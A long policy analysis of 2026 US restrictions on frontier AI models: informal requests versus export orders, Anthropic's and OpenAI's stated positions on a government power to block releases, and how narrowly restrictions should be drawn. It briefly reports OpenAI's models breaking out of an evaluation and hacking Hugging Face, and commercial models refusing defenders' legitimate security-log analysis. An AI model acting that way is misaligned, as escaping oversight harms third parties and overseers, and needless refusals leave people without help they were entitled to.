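Informal requests have advantages, especially while nobody knows what good rules would look like. Officials could not have written a sound standard for GPT-5.6 in June because the tests it would depend on did not exist. They could still ask for a short delay, examine the model and learn from the experience. Altman thought such testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go much more smoothly.

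A request is also easy to adjust. OpenAI and the government could add customers one at a time, and OpenAI expected the list to grow within a week. To make a similar change to the order against Anthropic, Lutnick had to send a new letter listing exempt organisations.

The request to OpenAI also did less damage than the June order, which took Fable away from everyone. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, and around 20 organisations had GPT-5.6 from the first day. Most of that difference comes from timing, since officials approached OpenAI before its launch and Anthropic after. An order issued before a launch would have spared customers the same disruption. But officials can raise a concern early more easily if they don't first have to find a legal basis for an order.

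Requests have a limited speed advantage over orders, and only when the company agrees. The June order took Fable offline within a day, and Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, compared with 13 days for the limits on GPT-5.6.

American drug recalls, which usually start with a request from the FDA, show that asking first can work well. Both sides know that if the company refuses, the agency can go to court, where the company can argue its case. An AI developer, however, can't be sure whether refusing a request would lead to an export order of doubtful legality, a Justice Department investigation or nothing at all.

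### Courts, predictability and favouritism

A request is very hard to challenge. When Legion LegalTech sued over the June order, it could ask the court to cancel a specific letter. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had no such document, because officially the decision was OpenAI's own. The business also could not tell whether the government had rejected it or OpenAI had never submitted its name.

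The developer has a better claim, at least in theory. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. But a developer would have to sue officials whose goodwill it wants for its next launch, convince the court that its model involves protected speech, and prove that the officials threatened it rather than merely persuaded it.

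Requests are also hard to predict. The test results that determine whether a model is covered are classified, the framework is unpublished, and companies are unsure who is in charge. Hiru News noted in late June that the request to OpenAI had come from the White House, but the order against Anthropic had come from Commerce. The order was also unclear, but Anthropic at least had a text that set out what it covered. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's whole approach volatile, including its orders.

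The senators feared that this uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that price matters more, and that many companies want models they can download and adapt. He agreed that unpredictability makes the problem worse, but added that China might also cut foreign users off from its best models. The damage to American developers is therefore plausible, but probably smaller than the senators' letter implies.

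Favouritism is the most serious problem. Early access to the best model is a commercial advantage, and officials can grant it without publishing a reason. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned after the Mythos refusal that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections.

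There is no direct evidence that officials chose GPT-5.6's early users for political reasons. Their treatment of different developers is a little more suspicious. On 22 June, while Mythos 5 was still under the June order, OpenAI updated its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber rivalled Mythos but met much less political resistance. Mythos 5 is a fairer comparison than Fable, which was open to the public, because both companies ran vetted programmes for their hacking models. Officials may have had good reasons to trust OpenAI's safeguards or customers more, but they did not publish any.

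An order can favour one company as easily as a request can, as the suspicions about Anthropic's treatment show. But an order leaves a document that a court or a congressional committee can examine. Officials could give requests some of the same protection by recording each one in writing, with the reason and an end date, and by publishing the criteria for choosing early users. They could still keep the technical details of any vulnerability secret, and the process need not take more than a day.

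## What AI developers said before and after they were restricted

Anthropic and OpenAI both complied with the government in June 2026 but objected. Anyone designing a power to restrict access has to decide how much weight to give those objections, because a company losing sales has a reason to criticise even a good restriction.

In judging a developer's objection, it helps to ask whether the company had stated it before officials restricted its model, and whether the government could accept it and still stop a dangerous release. Anthropic objected to how officials had used their power to restrict models, but did not change its mind about whether they should have such a power. Under OpenAI's preferred system, the government could not refuse a release. OpenAI had opposed prior approval since at least 2025, although its chief executive had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023.

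### The statements in order

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a full proposal shortly before the government restricted their models. OpenAI's was a blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduced with critical commentary. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on the same day as Amodei's essay on AI policy.

| Date | Company | Position on government control of releases |
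|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Altman asks senators for an agency that would license the most capable models |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Expects outside testing to become a legal requirement for wide release |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman tells senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorses California's disclosure law |
| Early June 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes mandatory government testing, with no power to block a release |
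| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Proposes that government be able to block or reverse a release |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic | Complies with the order, repeats its support for a blocking power, and objects to the process |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | Complies with the request but opposes it as a long-term default |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Makes voluntary commitments and asks for binding rules that apply equally to all developers |
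| 12 September 2026 | Both | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down, and Altman agrees |
| 29 September 2026 | Both | Sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Warns investors that similar restrictions could recur |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes that developers agree on limits to AI capability |

### Anthropic before the order

In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic compared the testing it wanted with safety tests for food, medicine and cars. It proposed a quick automated test for the largest models, designed to err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers. Experts would examine any model the test flagged. Anthropic wanted the law to require only a few tests. It did not spell out who would stop a model that failed them. It also warned that a major accident could provoke "knee-jerk" regulation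 that was stifling and ineffective.

In 2025 the company focused on disclosure. It backed California's law and opposed a plan to block state AI rules for ten years, according to Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI*, which relays a CNBC report. This put it at odds with the administration, and that October David Sacks accused it of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

In June 2026, Amodei explained why he now wanted more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. So a detailed law would probably have created pointless duties and missed the real risks, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later. He thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability had now supplied that evidence, and that biological risks might soon follow. He also thought the most powerful systems might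 one day need stricter rules than he was proposing, because they would be more like nuclear materials than aircraft.

Anthropic's position therefore changed before the order, and it moved towards giving the government more power. So it is hard to dismiss the June proposal as one the company invented to excuse its own conduct.

The framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. It covers four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test for these dangers and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the report.

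A government agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

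The agency could seek fines or a ban on further model releases until the developer fixed the problem. "In extreme cases" it could also seek limits on the use of models already deployed. Anthropic had therefore accepted in writing, two days before Fable was restricted, that a government might sometimes have to end users' access to a model.

### The framework's conditions and the June order

No law required Commerce to follow Anthropic's proposal, so the comparison below is a test of the company's consistency, not of the order's legality.

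| Condition in the framework | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| The danger belongs to one of the four categories | Probably met: officials were worried about hacking, though the letter did not explain this |
| A risk assessment or independent evaluation has found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards | Apparently not met: officials relied on Amazon's report and the NSA's view of it |
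| Only an extreme case justifies limits on a deployed model | Disputed: Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same things |
| Limits go only as far as the danger requires | Not met for Mythos, whose users Anthropic had already vetted |
| The agency acts only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk | Not met: Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation |
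| The agency has to go to court, or an emergency measure lapses unless a court upholds it | Not met: no court was involved and the order had no end date |
| Equally capable models face the same standard | Doubtful: GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that it could find the same flaws |
| The developer can get a quick ruling from a court | Not met |

The order fails most of these conditions, but Anthropic had offered the last four as options that legislators could combine as they liked. A legislature could, for example, adopt the framework's penalties without giving courts any special role and still be following Anthropic's proposal. In his essay, Amodei did insist that any blocking power include protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

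The framework also weakens any complaint that the government acted too fast, because one of its options lets an agency impose a temporary restriction before a court has ruled if there is an imminent risk of catastrophe. Officials who believed the bypass posed such a risk could have used such a power on 12 June, provided they could also show one of the listed violations.

Amazon's researchers found the bypass, but Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator because it has a financial interest in Anthropic. If legislators barred the agency from relying on its own view of the risk, officials who received an alarming report from a company like Amazon would have to wait for a qualified evaluator to confirm it. That limit would make the agency weaker than the FAA, which Amodei says he wants to use as a model for regulation. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on its own judgement before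 it knew what had caused the crashes.

Anthropic's objection nevertheless passes both parts of the test. Its statement on 12 June repeated its position from two days earlier that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was too little reason to recall a model, and accepting that argument would still leave the government free to act on better evidence.

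Anthropic's claim that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases is less well supported, because the company was guessing at what that standard was. The letter gave no details, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. The claim would be true if officials treated any narrow jailbreak as enough to justify a restriction.

### What Anthropic accepted, and what it said later

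When Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the terms included almost none of the protections the company had proposed. Anthropic's commitments were voluntary, and no court or independent evaluator had a role in deciding whether it had kept them. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce cited these commitments, along with a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, as grounds for lifting the controls.

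Anthropic's announcement that day called the result a "constructive resolution" and did not repeat the complaint that the order had been unfair. It still asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to every frontier developer. The company had accepted an arrangement it considered inferior while it could not sell its best product, which is evidence of a weak bargaining position rather than a change in its beliefs.

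The same announcement proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave the user much more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy to discover. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also stood to gain from them. It had defended Fable by arguing that the jailbreak unlocked only what weaker models already offered, and such a jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

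By September Amodei was asking for more restraint than the framework required. In an essay on 12 September he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His two main reasons, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, were AI's growing ability to improve itself and an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's website. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reports that he proposed that each developer give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, that the industry agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments co-ordinate internationally.

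Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. It also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone but refuse to follow it alone, since a developer that slows down by itself may only give the lead to a less careful one. But this means that Anthropic has so far given up little by supporting a slowdown.

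The filing also covers the June order. Anthropic told investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Elsewhere in the filing, it admitted that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). That admission supports having someone outside the company check its decisions, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think, because companies list even remote risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

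### OpenAI's reversal and its objection

Before the US government had restricted any OpenAI model, the company changed its position on whether AI developers should need government approval. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The two positions are incompatible, and the later one opposes requiring approval before release, not just a badly designed licence.

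The blueprint of June 2026 falls between the two, but closer to the second. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, perhaps because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

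OpenAI defends this design by arguing that elected governments should make the rules, but that no single institution should be the gatekeeper for every release. Developers would remain liable for severe harm. Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the institute's commentary, replies that neither liability nor disclosure would stop a dangerous release. She also points out that the deadline would make the system weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would address OpenAI's reasonable worry about endless delay while letting the evaluators finish their work.

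The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Khan warns that under OpenAI's plan Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them.

OpenAI's response to the limits on GPT-5.6 was largely consistent with its blueprint. OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman told staff in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported. The blueprint would have let the government delay GPT-5.6 for testing, so the 13-day wait did not in itself conflict with OpenAI's proposal. But OpenAI had not proposed letting officials approve individual customers. According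 to Axios, the company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that it would need government clearance for each of about 20 partners.

OpenAI passes the first part of the test because it stated its objection in advance. It fails the second part because, if the government accepted OpenAI's position in full, it could test a model and publicise the results but could not keep a dangerous one off the market after the deadline.

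OpenAI moved towards restraint in the autumn, though not clearly towards government control. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. In September he promised to give outside evaluators the access Amodei had described. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Such an agreement could stop a release that the June blueprint would have allowed, but proposing an agreement among developers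 does not show that OpenAI now accepts a government veto.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of these four companies is publicly known to have received a US government order or request to withhold a model, so nobody can compare what they said before and after one. Their general statements show how much of the industry might accept a binding government power to restrict models.

The leaders of Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September, agreeing that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The steps are internal controls and audits, so a developer could support making all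 of them compulsory and still oppose any power to block a release.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems the most comfortable with self-regulation. He has played down fears of runaway AI, and in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) he called the accord "a significant positive step". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, thought the essay's direction was right but its details needed work. Neither Musk nor Hassabis committed to a particular law in his reply.

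Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but was not among the six company leaders who signed. Microsoft's most concrete contribution has been its work with Anthropic, Amazon and Google on the jailbreak scale. The scale would help a government decide when to act, whether or not Microsoft wants governments to have that power. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

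### Why the companies took these positions

New evidence of danger explains Anthropic's move from disclosure to a blocking power well. Mythos showed its hacking ability in April, and the company published its framework in June, before the order. New evidence also fits Altman's move towards restraint, which came in a year when OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. But it does not explain why he turned against licensing between 2023 and 2025, since models were becoming more capable throughout.

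Politics and commercial interest better explain Altman's earlier change of position on licensing. By May 2025 the White House wanted lighter regulation, and OpenAI was its partner. Trump had announced Stargate, a huge data-centre venture involving the company, the day after he took office. OpenAI's blueprint also protects its ability to release models on schedule. Altman may simply have come to think that licensing would do more harm than good, which is a respectable view. His public statements alone don't show which explanation is right.

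Anthropic's commercial interests are harder to judge because strict rules could both help and hurt the company. They could burden its competitors, as Sacks alleges, but the framework exempts any developer that earns and spends less than its thresholds. A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic. Semafor reports that most of its fights with the White House have made it more attractive to the engineers it wants to hire, and an analysis from Fudan University describes Amodei's June essay as partly an advertisement to investors. Yet the day after launching its newest product, Anthropic asked for a power that officials could use against that product. A company that cared only about sales would probably have asked for something less risky.

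Commercial pressure explains the 30 June settlement much better than it explains the framework. Semafor noted that it is hard for a company to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion when one of its main products is off the market. Each week of delay made it more expensive for Anthropic to hold out for a fairer process.

Fear of retaliation probably mattered too. Fortune (2026) reported that, two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was celebrating the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic "forever". According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report, the company warned in its filing that its views on AI policy could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of the rules, lost government contracts and visa problems for its staff. Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of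 its revenue, so it could survive losing them all. Another export order is a much greater threat because it could cut off the company's commercial customers.

OpenAI also had reason to be afraid. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval from government agencies. But Altman told his staff that complying was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. Both accounts may be accurate, because cooperation is the fastest route if a company expects officials to obstruct a release they haven't approved.

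Fear explains the companies' actions better than it explains their statements. Both complied quickly, but neither endorsed the officials' process. In September Amodei also asked for a slowdown that Trump plainly did not want, a request that a frightened company would have avoided. Anthropic's proposals probably reflect its leaders' beliefs, though practical constraints shaped its settlement. OpenAI's record before the autumn is easier to explain by commercial and political convenience, but convenience does not readily explain its costly decision to halt a rollout in September.

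### What later conduct would show

Democrats will take control of Congress in 2027 and intend to regulate AI, so the companies will soon have to take positions on bills. If Anthropic means what it wrote in June, it should support a bill with a blocking power even when the bill would delay its own next launch. If it lobbies for broad exceptions once the rules begin to affect its sales, commercial interest will look like the better explanation of what it wrote.

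The change in Congress will also help to show whether fear influenced OpenAI's position. Supporting regulation should become politically safer, although the same administration will still control export licences. If OpenAI then accepts a government veto, its earlier opposition was probably due at least partly to politics. If it still opposes a veto but supports strong testing and liability, that would suggest a settled belief that governments should not be gatekeepers.

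A company's reaction when officials restrict a competitor would be especially revealing, because its principles and commercial interests would conflict. Anthropic has asked for equal treatment and sound evidence, so it should object if the government withdraws an OpenAI or xAI model because of a minor jailbreak, even though Anthropic would gain customers. OpenAI's beliefs would face a similar test if officials tried to stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model.

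A company that follows the evidence should also be willing to change its mind in either direction. Amodei justified stricter rules by pointing to new dangers, so he should support looser ones if better safeguards or tests show that a danger has receded. Altman and Brockman's proposal for capability limits needs a similar check, since OpenAI would have to hold back a valuable model that reached a limit and let outsiders confirm that the model was held back.

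Anthropic's response to the next serious jailbreak may be the clearest evidence of its priorities. The company has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately if a jailbreak falls into the most severe class on its scale, but it has not promised to withdraw the model. In June it declined to take Fable down voluntarily, but it could argue then that the flaw was minor. If outside experts find a flaw that scores high on Anthropic's scale and the fixes do not work, the company will have to choose between protecting its revenue and following the standard it helped to write.

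## Choosing how broad a restriction should be

In June 2026 officials were worried about hacking, but the restrictions they obtained on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also stopped people from using those models to translate letters or check spreadsheets. Anthropic's eventual fix for Fable was a much narrower filter aimed mainly at one technique. For a model that runs on its developer's computers, the best default is to block the dangerous function for everyone except vetted users. A government has good reason to block a whole model if the danger comes from the model itself, if targeted restrictions have failed, or if the developer is about to publish the weights.

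### Six dimensions of breadth

A restriction can cover a whole model or one function, everyone or a few users, all uses or particular ones, and the whole world or a few countries. It can last a day or a decade, and it can apply to remote access, the weights, or both. These choices are largely independent, so a restriction can be broad in one respect and narrow in another.

Functions and uses are easy to confuse. Finding flaws in a program is a function. A hospital and a gang that both look for flaws in the hospital's systems are putting that function to different uses. A developer can block a function by filtering requests, but it can block a use only if it knows who is asking and whose computers are involved.

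BIS combined these dimensions differently in a rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will give companies based in or controlled from China and certain other countries remote access to a lot of computing power. The threshold is roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The same rule finally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so Commerce can no longer simply start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

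| Dimension | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request on GPT-5.6 | November rule on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or function | Two whole models | Three whole models | Computing power above a threshold |
| Users | All foreign nationals | Everyone except about 20 approved customers | Companies based in or controlled from listed countries |
| Uses | All | All | Nearly all, with an exception for some recommendation systems |
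| Places | Worldwide | Worldwide | Data centres anywhere |
| Duration | Until further notice (18 days in the end) | No fixed end (13 days in the end) | Until BIS changes the rule |
| Remote access or weights | Both, as Commerce read it | Remote access | Remote access to chips |

### Put the limit where the danger lies

US export law distinguishes dangerous items from dangerous recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and a separate Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, to which exports need a licence because of who the recipients are. A government designing a restriction on a model can make the same distinction by asking whether the model would still be dangerous if only honest people used it.

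A restriction should cover the whole model if vetting customers would not prevent the harm. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models committed the July break-in at Hugging Face while the company was evaluating them. Vetting customers would not have prevented that. A restriction should also cover the whole model if it is so capable that one mistake in vetting would be disastrous. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August because it had reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests.

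By the same reasoning, a targeted restriction is better when the danger comes from a few users. The Atlantic Council criticises the June order on this ground, arguing that export controls work by targeting defined end uses, such as developing a weapon, rather than by taking a service away from an entire class of users.

The principle can mislead when one set of weights supports several products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so an official could have reasoned that the danger lay in the model and that both products had to be withdrawn. But Fable's users reached that model only through filters that blocked hacking requests, and officials' actual worry was that the filters would fail. R&D World reports that their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights, but that Fable 5.1 sends the general public's flagged questions about life-science research to a different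 model, Opus 5.

### Take the narrowest measure that works

European and American law both favor narrow measures, though to different degrees. Under the European Union's principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and not impose burdens disproportionate to the aim. American courts require the least restrictive means when a government restricts speech because of its content. For other restrictions on speech, the Supreme Court held in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) that the government may use a broader measure, provided it doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. If a court treated access to a model as speech, the government would probably argue for this more lenient test.

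Sometimes only a broad measure works. Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak online and the developer needs three days to fix it. Anyone with an ordinary account can now get past the filters, so limiting the blocked functions to vetted users no longer works. The narrowest effective measure is to withdraw the public version for those three days, while organisations that have already been vetted keep their access.

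Officials can misapply this principle by counting only how many people a restriction affects. A block on hacking functions affects far fewer people than a recall, but many of them are defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff investigating the July break-in asked leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

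Hugging Face was lucky that a good open model existed and that it had the machines to run one. A hospital in the same position might have had neither. A short recall that inconveniences a million students could do less harm than a permanent filter that leaves a hospital without help during an attack.

### Judge an order by its real effect

If a developer can obey an order only by shutting down a model, officials should have to justify a shutdown. The European Union's treaties apply the same reasoning to trade. They forbid member states to restrict imports from each other by quota or by "measures having equivalent effect", so a government cannot escape the ban on quotas by calling its restriction a labelling rule. Transformer argued that Anthropic could obey the June order only by withdrawing the models from everyone, and that the administration knew this when it imposed a rule about foreigners.

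The principle sometimes favours an openly broad order. If officials believed that nobody should use Fable until Anthropic had fixed a flaw, temporarily withdrawing it for everyone would have been more honest than banning foreigners from using it. It would also have let Congress and the courts debate the real question. Export law gives Commerce no clear power to order such a withdrawal. That gap is a reason for Congress to write a better law, but it does not justify officials using nationality as a substitute.

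An order should not be judged by its effect alone, however, because the developer controls part of that effect. A company that never checked who its customers were might have to cut off all of them to comply with a targeted order, and could then complain that the order was too broad. A government can prevent this by telling developers in advance which distinctions they must be able to make, such as between verified organisations and anonymous accounts. A company that ignored this requirement would be responsible for the wider shutdown. No such requirement existed in June, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it had no way to separate Fable's American users from the rest.

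### Be stricter before the weights are public

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. The order has to come before publication, because a later one would protect nothing. The same is true of model weights, so delaying their publication for everyone may be the narrowest restriction available.

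*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and would never allow free downloads of the most capable models. People would use them through the developer's computers, with identity checks, logs and access that the developer can revoke. The proposal also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a model under any conditions. A ceiling makes sense for a model that its developer cannot control, because logs and identity checks only help control the people who use it.

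A strict restriction achieves little, though, if an equally capable open model already exists. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that once open models catch up with a closed one, the closed model's developer may do better to encourage as many defenders as possible to use it. Withholding open weights also deprives defenders of models that no provider's filter can block, and Hugging Face needed such a model in July.

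Officials should also avoid using this argument for models that only their developers will run. OpenAI could have reversed the release of GPT-5.6 at any time by switching the model off, although some harm might have been irreversible by then.

### Treat equally capable models alike

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not restricted equally violent books and cartoons. The Court said such a gap raises doubts about whether a government is pursuing its stated aim or disfavouring a particular speaker. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, the June order raises the same doubts.

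Equal treatment can require a restriction to cover more models. If a certain level of hacking ability is too dangerous for public release, every model that reaches it should be restricted, including those of companies the government favors.

David Sacks used a similar principle to argue for fewer restrictions. In a July post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His example was Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One developer who had used it reported that it fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, but this was not a controlled test. Sacks has a good point about tasks that a widely available foreign model performs equally well. But if the government applied his rule to everything, American models would only have to be as safe as those of the least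 careful developer in the world.

The principle also misleads if regulators judge models "equally capable" without considering their safeguards. OpenAI based GPT-5.6-Cyber on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then trained it specifically for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison on a set of sensitive hacking requests, the public version of Sol completed 1.5 per cent and the Cyber model completed 95 per cent. A regulator that treated the two alike would have to allow everyone to use the Cyber model or take Sol away from everyone. The principle should instead require equal treatment of models that pose equal risk with their safeguards in place.

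### Identity checks and nationality

Any limit on users depends on knowing who they are. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for people who wanted fewer refusals on security work. Since June, individuals who use its most permissive hacking models have also needed phishing-resistant logins, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). These logins make accounts harder to steal, but an approved user can still share what the model produces, and a front company can still pass the identity checks with real documents. When a business buys access for its staff, the developer may know the business but not the individual user.

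Nationality is harder to check than identity. Gizmodo pointed out that a driving licence in most American states doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen. Anthropic's plans for identity checks would not have solved this in June, because its new privacy policy applied only to consumer accounts and did not take effect until July. PPC Land reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order, although an article on Mondaq presumed that the company had changed it to comply. Anthropic denied that the checks had anything to do with Fable.

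Nationality would be a poor test of danger even if it could be checked perfectly. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence, but nearly all foreign users have no connection to a spy agency, and American criminals could have kept their access. A nationality rule also divides teams. Mondaq notes that employees in the United States might have a tool they could not share with foreign colleagues, even those in the same office. Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Such controls would be a lot of work for a law firm with a few Canadian programmers who do not pose the threat the rule is meant to address.

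Nationality is a more reasonable criterion for employees who handle a frontier model's weights. There are few of them, their employer already knows who they are, and a leak would be permanent. Even for these employees, nationality should prompt a closer check rather than an automatic ban.

The November chip rule is better targeted because it depends on where a company has its headquarters and who controls it, not on its staff's nationality, so a Chinese engineer at a Canadian company does not trigger it. Jones Day explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries, and that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A supplier has "knowledge" even if it is only aware that something is highly probable, so it cannot simply avoid finding out. A similar rule for models could require developers to refuse organisations controlled from named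 countries. It would catch careless buyers and large companies more easily than an intelligence service with a convincing front company.

Limits based on place have the same weakness. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), BIS now requires more licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Chips at least have to cross a border, whereas someone using a model remotely can appear to be in another country by sending their traffic through a server there.

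### Vetted-user programmes

A vetted-user programme blocks risky functions by default and unlocks them for people with a good reason to use them. In May 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels. The default level had the standard safeguards. Verified cybersecurity defenders got fewer refusals when they reviewed code, analysed malware or tested fixes. A smaller group, whose authorised work included staging attacks on their own systems, could use the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber under stronger verification and account controls. OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked verified defenders from using the model to steal credentials or attack other people's systems.

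OpenAI reorganised the programme in August into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive testing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Sol completed 2.0 per cent of the sensitive requests described above for Blue members, barely more than for the general public. Only Red members can use the Cyber model, which completed 95 per cent. Someone wrongly admitted to Blue therefore gains very little that would help an attack, but the same mistake with Red could be serious. A government that requires vetting should concentrate its checks on the level that gives access to the dangerous ability, and admit ordinary defenders to the lower level quickly.

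Anthropic vets users of its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted organisations. R&D World reports that the company developed its programme for life-science research with the US government and invites only selected American organisations to take part. This protects against unknown users but excludes foreign laboratories that may be working on the same diseases as the invited organisations.

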